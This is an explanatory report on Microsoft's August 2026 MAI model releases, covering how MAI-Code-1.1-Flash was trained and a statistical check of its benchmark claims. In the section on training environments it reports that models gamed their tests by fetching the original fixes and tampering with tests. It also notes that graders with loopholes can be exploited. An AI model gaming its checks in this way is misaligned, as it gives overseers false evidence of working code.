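# Microsoft's August 2026 model releases: MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, MAI-Image-2.6 and the MAI-Thinking-1 preview

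## What Microsoft released in August 2026, and the terms needed to judge it

Microsoft AI (MAI) is the Microsoft division led by Mustafa Suleyman, and the models it trains carry the MAI name. On Monday 10 August 2026, it announced MAI-Image-2.6, which makes and edits pictures. On 11 August, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a model for writing and changing software, began to reach users of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. On 12 August, Microsoft opened MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model, to any Azure cloud customer who wanted to try it.

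MAI-Image-2.6 takes a written description, with or without existing pictures to work from, and returns a picture. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash takes text and images (such as an instruction, source code or a screenshot of a web page) and returns text, most of it code. MAI-Thinking-1 takes and returns only text. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model's catalogue page, rules out images, audio and video. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate working, known as a chain of thought, before it answers, and writes more of it for harder questions.

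### The June models behind the August releases

All three go back to 2 June 2026, when Microsoft announced seven MAI models at Build, its annual developer conference. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) lists them under five headings. Microsoft uses "Flash" to mean a fast, cheap model. The total is seven only if the Flash versions of the image and voice models are counted separately, as they are in the keynote transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

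| Model of 2 June | What it does | What happened on 10–12 August |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 | Makes and edits images | MAI-Image-2.6 updates it |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | The same, faster and cheaper | Nothing (a 2.6 Flash came in September) |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Writes and edits code | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash updates it |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasons in text | Same model, open to more users |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turns speech into text, in 43 languages | Nothing |
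| MAI-Voice-2 | Turns text into speech, in 15 languages | Nothing |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | The same, faster and cheaper | Nothing |

Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* lists text as the June coding model's only input. Image input is the most visible addition in the August version, which GitHub also described as better at following instructions and using tools, at a list price 73% lower. In June, GitHub (2026) started with a limited set of people on its individual plans, and only in the Visual Studio Code editor. The August rollout added business and enterprise customers and most of the other programs in which Copilot runs.

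Between Build and the August release, Microsoft AI added a more expensive image model, MAI-Image-2.5-Pro. *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* describes it as the division's highest-fidelity image model to date. The August announcement nevertheless compares MAI-Image-2.6 with the standard MAI-Image-2.5.

MAI-Thinking-1 is the one most easily misread, because a reader who comes across it in August news may assume a new model. In June Microsoft AI, in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), offered it only in private preview, that is, by invitation. For August the division put a note about the public preview at the top of the same page, now titled *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), and left the June benchmark scores below it as they were. The version label in Microsoft's catalogue is still 2026-06-01. (The missing hyphens mean nothing. Microsoft writes the names both ways, and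 "MAI Code 1.1 Flash" and "MAI-Code-1.1-Flash" are one model.)

### Where and when people could use them

Microsoft owns GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub Copilot is the site's AI assistant for programmers. GitHub says Copilot suggests code as the programmer types, answers questions in a chat window, helps at the command line and, on some plans, makes a whole set of changes and submits them for review. Copilot offers several models, from Microsoft and other companies, but is not a model itself. The user picks a model from a menu or lets Copilot choose.

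Microsoft Foundry is the part of Azure where organisations can add AI models to their own software. A customer chooses a model from a catalogue and deploys it, which gives the customer's programs an address to send requests to. According to Microsoft, browsing is free and charges begin with deployment. Some of the documents on the August models still use Foundry's earlier name, Azure AI Foundry.

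Two websites also matter for the image model. Arena is a public site where visitors compare the outputs of two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. MAI Playground is Microsoft's site for trying MAI models in a browser.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Where people could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | MAI-Thinking-1 | Foundry, by invitation |
| 10 August | MAI-Image-2.6 | Arena only |
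| 11 August | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | GitHub Copilot, in stages; Foundry, in preview |
| 12 August | MAI-Thinking-1 | Foundry, in public preview |
| 14 August | MAI-Image-2.6 | MAI Playground; Foundry, in private preview |
| 4 September | MAI-Image-2.6 and MAI-Image-2.6-Flash | Foundry, in public preview; first release in the EU |

The image model's launch day was mostly an announcement. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) directed readers to Arena, where the model had just placed second in making images from text. It said the model would reach the Playground "later this week" and Foundry "soon". In June, by contrast, Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* (2026) had directed developers straight to Foundry.

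The row for 14 August is partly a reconstruction, because Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) gives that day as the release date and lists the Playground and a private preview in Foundry as the first channels, but doesn't date each channel. The September date is firmer, since Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026) is the announcement of the public preview. In a roundup of Foundry news, Microsoft (2026) listed the image model under 31 July. That date matches the version label in the catalogue entry, Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6* (2026), and is probably when the model was built, not when it was launched.

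### Tokens, context windows and parameters

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rare word, or a name from a program such as "getInvoiceTotal", is split into several. Companies also charge for the use of models by the token. At an invented price of $2 per million output tokens, an answer of 5,000 tokens would cost one cent.

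The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the instructions, any accompanying documents or code, and the conversation so far. MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash both have a window of 256,000 tokens, which Microsoft AI equates to a 600-page document. An archive twice that length would not fit, so a person or program would have to choose which parts to give the model. In Foundry, either model can write up to 64,000 tokens in a single reply.

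Parameters are the numbers in a model that are set during training. A formula that estimates the price of a house as *a* times its floor area plus *b* has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and training it means finding the values that best fit past sales. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters. Microsoft says MAI-Image-2.6 has 20 billion, not counting embeddings, the parameters that turn input into numbers the model can work on.

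The two text models are mixtures of experts, so they have an active parameter count as well as a total. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture of experts, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. If a layer has 100 experts and the router picks four, the other 96 are not used for that token, though the router may pick some of them for the next one. The active parameters are the ones used for a given token.

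| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | about 1 trillion | 35 billion | about 3.5% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 138 billion | 5 billion | about 3.6% |

The active parameter count largely determines how much computing each token takes, and therefore much of the model's speed and running cost. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, because every expert has to be in memory in case the router picks it. Confusing the two leads to large mistakes about what hardware can run a model. On the day of the June launch, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, mistook the active counts for the totals. He published a correction after seeing the total of 137 billion on the coding model's card. Microsoft had encouraged the mistake in its keynote by saying the coding model had "just 5B parameters".

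### How a model learns

Training comes in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model is trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Given "The capital of France is", it produces a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make "Paris" more likely. For MAI-Thinking-1, the text included code, academic papers, books, mathematical and scientific web pages, and a large amount of general web content. After pre-training, a model can continue a text plausibly but is poor at doing what a user asks.

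Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good response. For example, "Explain this error message in two sentences" might be paired with a clear two-sentence explanation. From many such pairs, the model learns to answer in the form the request calls for. The responses don't have to come from people, and for MAI-Thinking-1 Microsoft used responses written by models.

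In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to favour attempts that score well. For example, the model might make eight attempts at writing a function that sorts invoices by date. An automatic test runs each one, three pass, and training makes attempts like those three more likely. An environment is a task together with the setting in which the model can act and receive a score. Suleyman compares environments to "training gyms". Microsoft AI says its coding environments contain software that actually runs, behave the same way every time, and grade the work with real test suites.

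The image model learned instead from pictures paired with written descriptions. Its basic task is to turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits the words.

### Agentic coding and the harness

In agentic coding, a model works through a task in many steps, whereas early coding assistants completed the line a programmer was typing. For example, someone reports that a shop's website shows the wrong delivery date for orders placed after midnight. The model searches the project for the code that calculates dates, opens two files, edits one and runs the tests. One test fails because the edit broke the handling of time zones, so the model reads the failure message, then edits the file and reruns the tests until they pass.

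A language model can do none of this alone because it only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. When the model writes a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the context window. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and returns the result. The harness also supplies the standing instructions and determines which tools the model can use. Foundry customers get MAI-Thinking-1 without a harness. According to Microsoft's catalogue page, the model has no tool interface of its own, and whoever builds it into an application is responsible for the security of any tool they connect.

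Microsoft trained and tested MAI-Code-1.1-Flash inside the harness that GitHub Copilot uses in production, according to the *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026). In another harness, the model has different tools and instructions, so it may perform better or worse.

### Preview and general availability

Software companies often let customers use a product before they are ready to fully support it. Microsoft's *Infrastructure Lifecycle FAQ* describes the release stages for Azure. A private preview is by invitation. A public preview is open to all Azure customers, though sometimes only in certain regions, and usually has no service level agreement (a contract that commits the provider to a standard such as minimum uptime). Unless it says otherwise, Microsoft does not intend previews for production, meaning the live systems a business depends on. At general availability, Microsoft supports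 production use and guarantees service levels.

Microsoft describes models with the Preview label in Foundry's catalogue as experimental, and warns that the weights (another word for parameters), the software that runs them and the format of requests can all change during the preview. A firm that built an invoice checker on such a model in August might find that it sorts some invoices differently in September, even though the firm hasn't changed its own code.

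All three August models entered the Foundry catalogue with the preview label. For the coding model, the label applies in Foundry but not in Copilot. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026), lists the model as in preview, while Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) describes it as "now in production in GitHub Copilot".

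## How MAI-Code-1.1-Flash was trained

Microsoft made MAI-Code-1.1-Flash by taking a smaller, partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1 and training it to work on code. The model card describes four stages.

| Stage | Material | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed checkpoint | A version of MAI-Thinking-1 with 5 billion active parameters | General knowledge of language, science and code |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A light round of selected examples | Following instructions and formats |
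| "mid2" | About 2 million synthetic agentic tasks | Practice at work that takes many steps |
| Reinforcement learning | More than 150,000 environments | Better results through trial and error |

### The compressed checkpoint

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash started from a checkpoint, or saved copy of a model's parameters, taken at the end of MAI-Thinking-1's mid-training. In mid-training, a model still learns to predict the next token, but from text richer in science, mathematics and code. MAI-Thinking-1 had not yet been through the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason at length. The coding model therefore started with MAI-Thinking-1's general knowledge but had to learn to reason and use tools in the later stages.

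The card does not explain how Microsoft got from a trillion parameters to 138 billion. The most likely method is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) contains two hints of this. Microsoft trained the coding model directly on text generated by checkpoints of MAI-Thinking-1, and one synthetic dataset is labeled "Mid-training RKLD". RKLD usually stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's, which researchers often use in distillation. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) ruled out only distillation from other companies' models.

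### Why 5 billion active parameters save computing but not memory

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash has an active share of about 3.6%. Microsoft has not published the number of experts in the model, but the share of experts in use is probably smaller than 3.6%, because MAI-Thinking-1 shows the same pattern. According to Microsoft's technical report, the router in MAI-Thinking-1 picks 8 of the 512 experts in a layer, which is 1.6%. The active share of the whole model is about twice that because some parts, such as the layers that relate tokens to one another, process every token.

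As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. That comes to 10 billion operations for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, 70 billion for MAI-Thinking-1, and 276 billion for an ordinary model with 138 billion parameters. A provider pays for this computation with every token.

The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, 138 billion parameters take up 276 gigabytes, whereas an ordinary model with 5 billion would need 10. In October, Microsoft AI released a version for customers' own computers with the parameters rounded to 3 bits each, which brings the total down to about 52 gigabytes. It still recommends a machine with more than 120 gigabytes of memory, since the context and other software need room too. A personal computer has to hold all the parameters for one user, whereas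 many users can share one copy in a data centre.

### Fine-tuning and 2 million practice tasks

Part of the supervised fine-tuning data, which Microsoft calls format fine-tuning data, standardises the model's output. This matters because the harness only carries out requests written in a form it recognises, and a missing bracket is enough to stop a file from opening. Another part, the "cold-start" data, prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce successful attempts if the model makes some.

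In the "mid2" phase, Microsoft then trained the model on about 2 million synthetic (AI-generated) tasks, in two stages from simpler to more complex. Microsoft says it chose synthetic data over human annotation because coding needs so many tasks with answers that a program can check. The card has no examples, but the datasets in the data summary include questions about single files, questions about whole repositories (a repository is a project's code together with its history) and tasks based on past changes. The tasks could plausibly progress from finding the line that calculates a delivery date to changing the calculation across several files.

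To keep the tasks "learnable" as the model improved, Microsoft also reworded requests, generated rubrics (checklists for grading), scored intermediate steps as well as final results, and built tasks around entire repositories. A model learns little from a task that it always solves or never solves. When training MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft ran up to 128 attempts at each problem and normally kept the problem only if between 10% and 80% of them succeeded. As a model improves, it solves more of the old problems on every attempt, so its developers need harder ones.

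### What one training environment contains

Microsoft has not publicly described the coding model's environments, but its technical report explains how it built the software environments for MAI-Thinking-1. Each is a container, a small, isolated computer system that the training software can start afresh for every attempt. The container holds a snapshot of a repository and all the other software the project needs. Each environment also includes a written problem statement and a set of tests.

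For the shop with the wrong delivery dates, the container would hold the code from just before a programmer fixed the fault, and the problem statement would describe the customer's complaint. Some tests would check orders placed after midnight, failing on the old code and having to pass after the model's edit. Others would check features that already work, such as payments and addresses, and would have to keep passing so that the model gets no credit for a repair that breaks something else. The model runs commands and edits files until it finishes or reaches a limit. A grader then runs the tests to score the attempt.

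Microsoft drew the problems from real projects, starting with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on public GitHub. It kept 4.87 million that met its conditions, such as a link to a reported issue, and could build containers for 2.08 million of them. Further checks left 265,617 environments, and in each one the tests consistently rejected an empty answer and accepted the original programmer's fix.

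Models also found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. Some searched the internet or the project's saved history for the original fix, and some tampered with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. It acknowledges that subtler tampering, such as altering the software that runs the tests, is harder to prevent.

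### Training inside the Copilot harness

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in the same harness that Copilot's users have, whereas it trained MAI-Thinking-1 on software tasks with two generic tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. By trial and error in the Copilot harness, a model can learn which tools Copilot provides, how to call them, what their error messages mean and when to stop. Microsoft AI argues that this makes the model "uniquely well suited" to Copilot, and that gains in its tests carry over to developers' daily work.

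The same habits can hurt performance in other harnesses. For example, a model may have learned to edit a file by quoting the exact text to replace, while another harness requires a list of changed line numbers. Several edits may then be rejected even if the model has correctly identified the bug, and each retry uses more tokens. Readers can't tell from the card how large this loss is, because Microsoft ran all its evaluations in Copilot's harness. Firms that get the model through Foundry have to supply their own harness, so they should test it on their own tasks rather than rely on the Copilot figures.

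Suleyman (2026) argues in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that every model in a product should be replaceable, so companies should build their harnesses independently of any one family of models. Copilot fits that advice because it offers a choice of models. But a firm that moves MAI-Code-1.1-Flash to a different harness loses some of the benefit of the model's training.

### Adaptive solution length

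Microsoft says the coding model keeps its answers to simple requests short and spends more reasoning on complex ones. It has not said how it trained the model to do this. The likely basis is a penalty that it used for MAI-Thinking-1, which reduces the score of an attempt by:

0.25 × (share of attempts at the problem that succeed) × (length of the attempt ÷ maximum length)

For an attempt of 16,000 tokens where the maximum is 64,000, the penalty is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.05 if the model solves the problem 80% of the time. If it solves the problem only 10% of the time, the penalty is 0.00625, an eighth as much. Training therefore discourages long answers mainly on problems the model usually solves, and leaves it room to work through hard ones. Microsoft removed the penalty in the last phase, when attempts could run to 128,000 tokens.

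Once the model is in use, it has no success rate for a problem and can estimate the difficulty only from the request and what it finds in the code. It may therefore reason too little about a problem that is harder than it looks.

Other small models also use more tokens on harder work. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash averaged 8,600 tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing reported bugs in real projects, and 17,000 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work where its pass rate was lower. The increase was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from 9,400 to 21,900.

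### The "hill-climbing machine" and the Excel model

Hill climbing is an old search method that makes a small change, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats. Microsoft uses the term "hill-climbing machine" for everything it needs to develop models this way, including the data, training software, environments and tests. The company releases a model, measures how well the model does, and trains the next version on what needs work. After the June release, for example, feedback from developers showed that command-line tasks and .NET (Microsoft's platform for building software) mattered to them, so Microsoft AI concentrated on those for version 1.1. The model changes only when Microsoft releases a new version, so it does not learn while people use it.

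The method can also adapt a model built for one product to another. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026), published on 23 July, describes how the division turned MAI-Code-1-Flash, the June coding model, into a model for spreadsheets. The division trained it in a reinforcement learning environment built around Excel so that it could learn the program's tools and how people work with spreadsheets.

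Microsoft AI says that, based on user feedback, the Excel model is "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks", at lower cost. It gives no figures and makes no such claim about less common tasks. Still, it judged the model good enough to put into a live product, which suggests that much of what the model learned from coding was useful in spreadsheets. The model first needed further training with Excel's own tools, as one would expect if part of its skill is specific to the harness.

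Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) also describes a version of the June model fine-tuned to find and patch security vulnerabilities. Microsoft AI plans to extend the approach to Outlook, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat. How well it works will depend on the graders, because further training against a grader with a loophole can make the model better at exploiting that loophole.

### What changed between the June and August cards

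Microsoft wrote the August model card by updating the June one, and it missed some lines.

| Line in the card | June: MAI-Code-1-Flash | August: MAI-Code-1.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 137 billion | 138 billion total, 5 billion active |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Training dates | March–May 2026 | March–August 2026 |
| Depends on | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash |
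| Starting point | Mid-training checkpoint | "Compressed" mid-training checkpoint |
| Distribution | Visual Studio Code only | All Copilot programs |
| "mid2" tasks | About 2 million | Same |
| Reinforcement learning environments | More than 150,000 | Same |
| End of pre-training data | December 2025 | Same |
| Copilot command line | Planned | Same, but out of date |
| Price | To be finalised | Same, but out of date |

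The last two rows are clearly out of date. GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash available on more Copilot surfaces* (2026) shows that even the June model was available on the command line by 18 June. GitHub announced the new model's lower list price on the day of the August release.

Microsoft describes the training in nearly the same words in both cards. The August description still includes no stage in which the model learns to interpret images, although that is the main new ability. According to the data summary, Microsoft added fewer than a million images, including screenshots and page layouts, in the later stages of training. The extra billion parameters may belong to the component that converts images into a form the model can process, but Microsoft does not say so.

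The card also doesn't explain how the new model depends on the June one. Microsoft may have continued training MAI-Code-1-Flash, or may have gone back to the compressed checkpoint and used the June model to generate or grade training data. It certainly used newer data, since the latest material dates from July 2026, compared with May in Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026). The figures of 2 million tasks and 150,000 environments may therefore describe only the June training, in which case the amount added for August is unknown.

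In its August announcement, Microsoft AI instead refers to "hundreds of thousands" of environments. This is consistent with "more than 150,000", and the announcement may count the June and August training together. What Microsoft counts as an environment can also vary. In the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, every software problem has its own environment, but the 130,000 tasks for general tool use share just over 150 environments. "More than 150,000" is the safer figure to quote, because it holds whether or not Microsoft added environments after June.

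## Checking the accuracy claims, with text and with screenshots

Microsoft AI promised "higher quality code" from MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, citing a 22% improvement over the June model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and a 15% improvement on .NET tasks. The model card adds scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs, and on three tests of building websites. The new model is probably better than the June one at command-line work, but their bug-fixing scores are too close to show which is better. The tests with images show no clear lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

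### What the two main tests ask a model to do

SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people reported, and programmers fixed, in 12 open-source Python projects. In one problem, from the website-building toolkit Django, the check on new usernames accepted a name with a line break at the end. The rule ended in the symbol `$`, which in Python matches at the very end of the text but also just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

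The model receives the text of the report and the project as it stood before the fix. It has to find and change the faulty rule without seeing the tests that will grade the result. As in Microsoft's training environments, some tests check the fix and others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

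Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, all done by typing commands. They include compiling programs, configuring systems, security and data science. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a set of results from a company that tests models, gives an example in which the model must train a program to classify Yelp reviews. To pass, the finished file must be smaller than 150 megabytes, classify at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews correctly, and be in a particular folder under a particular name.

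Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its tasks in version 2.1, which dates from May 2026. One task's instructions had asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect.

### 22% is 11 points

Microsoft compared the new model with the June model and with two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The table gives Microsoft's pass rates and the number of tasks each rate implies.

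| Test | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | MAI-Code-1-Flash (June) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, 500 tasks | 72.6% (363) | 71.6% (358) | 69.8% (349) | 69.2% (346) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 62.9% (56) | 51.7% (46) | 49.4% (44) | 60.7% (54) |

The 22% is a relative gain. The pass rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 51.7% to 62.9%, or 11.2 percentage points, and 11.2 ÷ 51.7 is 21.7%. The new model solved ten more of the 89 tasks. A reader who took 22% to mean 22 percentage points would expect a pass rate of almost 74%.

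Relative gains are a legitimate measure, but they depend heavily on the starting point. A model that went from one solved task to two would have improved by 100%. The announcement leaves out the relative gain on SWE-Bench Verified, which is 1.4%.

The June model's baseline score also changed, from the 54.8% Microsoft reported in June on Terminal-Bench 2 to 51.7% on version 2.1. Most models score higher on version 2.1 because some of the old tasks were faulty. Haiku 4.5, for example, rose from 41.6% to 49.4% in Microsoft's figures. Measured from 54.8%, the improvement would be 8.1 points, or 15%. That comparison mixes two versions of the test, so it can't replace Microsoft's, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figure of 22%.

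### How much of the gain could be luck

A benchmark is a sample of the work a model might do, and another sample of similar tasks would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary for this reason. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The new model's standard error on SWE-Bench Verified is √(0.726 × 0.274 ÷ 500), or 2.0 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, which has only 89 tasks, it is 5.1 points. The gap between two models has a larger standard error than either score, because both scores are uncertain. It equals the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

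| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash against | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June model, SWE-Bench Verified | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Haiku 4.5, SWE-Bench Verified | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, SWE-Bench Verified | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| June model, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 0.3 |

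Researchers usually want the value in the last column to be at least about 2 before they rule out chance, and none of the six gaps reaches that. On Terminal-Bench, where the headline gain is 11.2 points, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in eight.

This calculation is a little too strict because it treats the models as if they had faced different tasks. They faced the same ones, so a task-by-task comparison can detect smaller differences. Suppose the new model solved everything the June model solved, plus ten more. Two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided only about once in 500 tries. If the new model instead solved 20 new tasks but failed ten that the June model had solved, equally good models would produce a split that uneven about one time in ten. Microsoft has published only the totals, which would be the same in both cases.

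On SWE-Bench Verified, even with the best possible breakdown, in which the new model gained five tasks and lost none, luck would produce a result that lopsided about one time in 16. Haiku 4.5's results show more directly how unsteady these scores are. Microsoft measured it at 66.6% in June and 69.8% in August, on the same test and in what it describes in both cards as the harness used to evaluate Copilot. That increase is three times as large as the one for Microsoft's own model.

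Microsoft probably gave each model one attempt per Terminal-Bench task. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which would be unlikely if they were averages over several attempts. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard uses five attempts per task, which reduces the effect of luck.

The command-line improvement is still more likely real than not, because Microsoft AI worked specifically on command-line tasks and the gap is in the expected direction. The true gain could be anything from almost nothing to more than 20 points, but it is more likely to be below 11 points than above, because companies tend to announce their best results.

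### Improvements without a published score

Nobody outside Microsoft can check the 15% gain on .NET tasks because Microsoft AI doesn't name the test or give the number of tasks or either model's score. If this figure is also relative, it could mean a rise from 20% to 23% or from 60% to 69%. SWE-Bench Verified doesn't test .NET, since all its projects are in Python. A company that writes in C#, the main .NET language, therefore has no public evidence to judge the model by.

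GitHub also listed instruction following and tool use among the improvements. The August card has no scores for either and refers to the June card for general benchmarks. The figures below are therefore for the June model, and the August model's may differ.

| June test | What it covers | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | More varied coding tasks | 51.2% | 35.2% |
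| SWE-Bench Multilingual | Coding in several languages | 65.5% | 62.7% |
| IF Bench | Following precise instructions | 75.0% | 46.1% |
| τ²-Bench | Using tools, in a telecoms setting | 71.7% | 54.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Biology, chemistry and physics questions | 84.6% | 73.2% |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 92.5% | 83.3% |
| Artifacts Bench | Visual coding | 36.4% | 36.6% |

The 16-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro is much more impressive than anything on SWE-Bench Verified, and it is odd that Microsoft did not repeat the test in August.

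### Every model ran in Microsoft's harness

Microsoft tested all four models in Copilot's harness with the same settings. This is the right comparison for someone choosing from Copilot's menu, since every model on the menu will run in that harness. It is a poor guide to which model is better in general, because only Microsoft's models had trained in that harness, which gave them an advantage. *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (Xu, 2026), a post for the Visual Studio Code team, presents training for the editor's own harness as a way to improve both quality and efficiency, which is a real benefit to users.

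Results for GPT-5.4 mini on the same 89 tasks show how much the setup matters. The highest score, listed in Snorkel AI's archived results table, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, is with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own command-line assistant. Terminus 2 is a general-purpose harness from the makers of Terminal-Bench.

| Harness | Source of the score | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Snorkel AI | 66.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | 60.7% |
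| Terminus 2 | Vals AI | 54.7% |
| Terminus 2 | Snorkel AI | 36.9% |

When each model runs in its own maker's harness, GPT-5.4 mini scores 66.1% and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash scores 62.9%. That gap could also easily be due to chance. Microsoft does not seem to have put its rivals at a disadvantage, since both scored higher in Copilot than in Vals AI's runs, where Haiku 4.5 scored 43.8%.

The two Terminus 2 results are 18 points apart with the same model and harness. The likely causes are differences in time limits and in how much reasoning the testers allowed. Microsoft says it used the same settings for every model but doesn't say what they were, so readers can't tell how much reasoning the rival models were allowed.

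Microsoft's two descriptions of the harness also differ. The announcement reports the 22% gain "in GitHub Copilot CLI", the command-line program, while the card mentions a "VS Code-based harness", which suggests the editor. The figures match, so both probably describe the same runs. The two programs may share most of their harness. If they don't, either command-line users or editor users are seeing results from a program they don't use.

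### Were these the right rivals?

Stronger small models were on sale by August 2026. Snorkel AI dates OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 26 June. The newsletter article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% one day before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash. That version is dated 31 July, eleven days before Microsoft's release. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that V4 Flash came close to Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's large models, on tests of complex coding.

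In Vals AI's runs, all in Terminus 2, Luna scored 79.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the new V4 Flash 67.0%. Those scores aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's 62.9% because the harness is different, but Luna and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash can be compared indirectly through GPT-5.4 mini. Luna beat it by 24 points in Terminus 2 and by about 10 in Codex CLI, whereas MAI-Code-1.1-Flash beat it by 2 in Copilot. So Luna was very probably the better model at this kind of work.

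Using Haiku 4.5 is easier to defend because, although it was old by then, Vals AI's list of 1 October has no newer Haiku. Leaving out Luna is harder to defend, since it had been available for more than six weeks and came from the same company as GPT-5.4 mini. Microsoft's comparison therefore supports the claim that its model kept up with the previous generation of small models, but not that it led the small models available in August.

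### SWE-Bench Verified had already lost much of its value

OpenAI helped create SWE-Bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because of faulty tests. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

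The other reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test's problems or answers during training. SWE-Bench Verified uses public projects, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three reproduced details they could only have known from training. Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of the Django username problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's ID number.

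OpenAI did not test Microsoft's models, and Microsoft has published no such check. Microsoft lists "SWE-Bench variants" among the datasets it used after pre-training, which gives some reason to suspect contamination. The phrase may only mean collections of other problems in the same format, which many developers use, and it doesn't prove that the model saw the 500 test problems. But the original fixes were public years before the model's training data ends.

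Contamination should affect the June and August models about equally, so it matters little for the gain between them and more for the absolute figure. A pass rate of 72.6% does not mean that the model will fix 73 of a company's next 100 bugs, since those bugs are new, the code is unfamiliar and the project may not be in Python. The sample is narrow even within Python, since three of the 12 projects supply 350 of the 500 problems, judging by the project counts Willison quotes.

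OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-Bench Verified, then audited it too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Microsoft has also switched to other tests. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026), a Chinese news report, names three tests behind Microsoft's accuracy claims for its next small model, MAI Code 2 Flash, in November. They include Terminal-Bench 2.1 but not SWE-Bench Verified.

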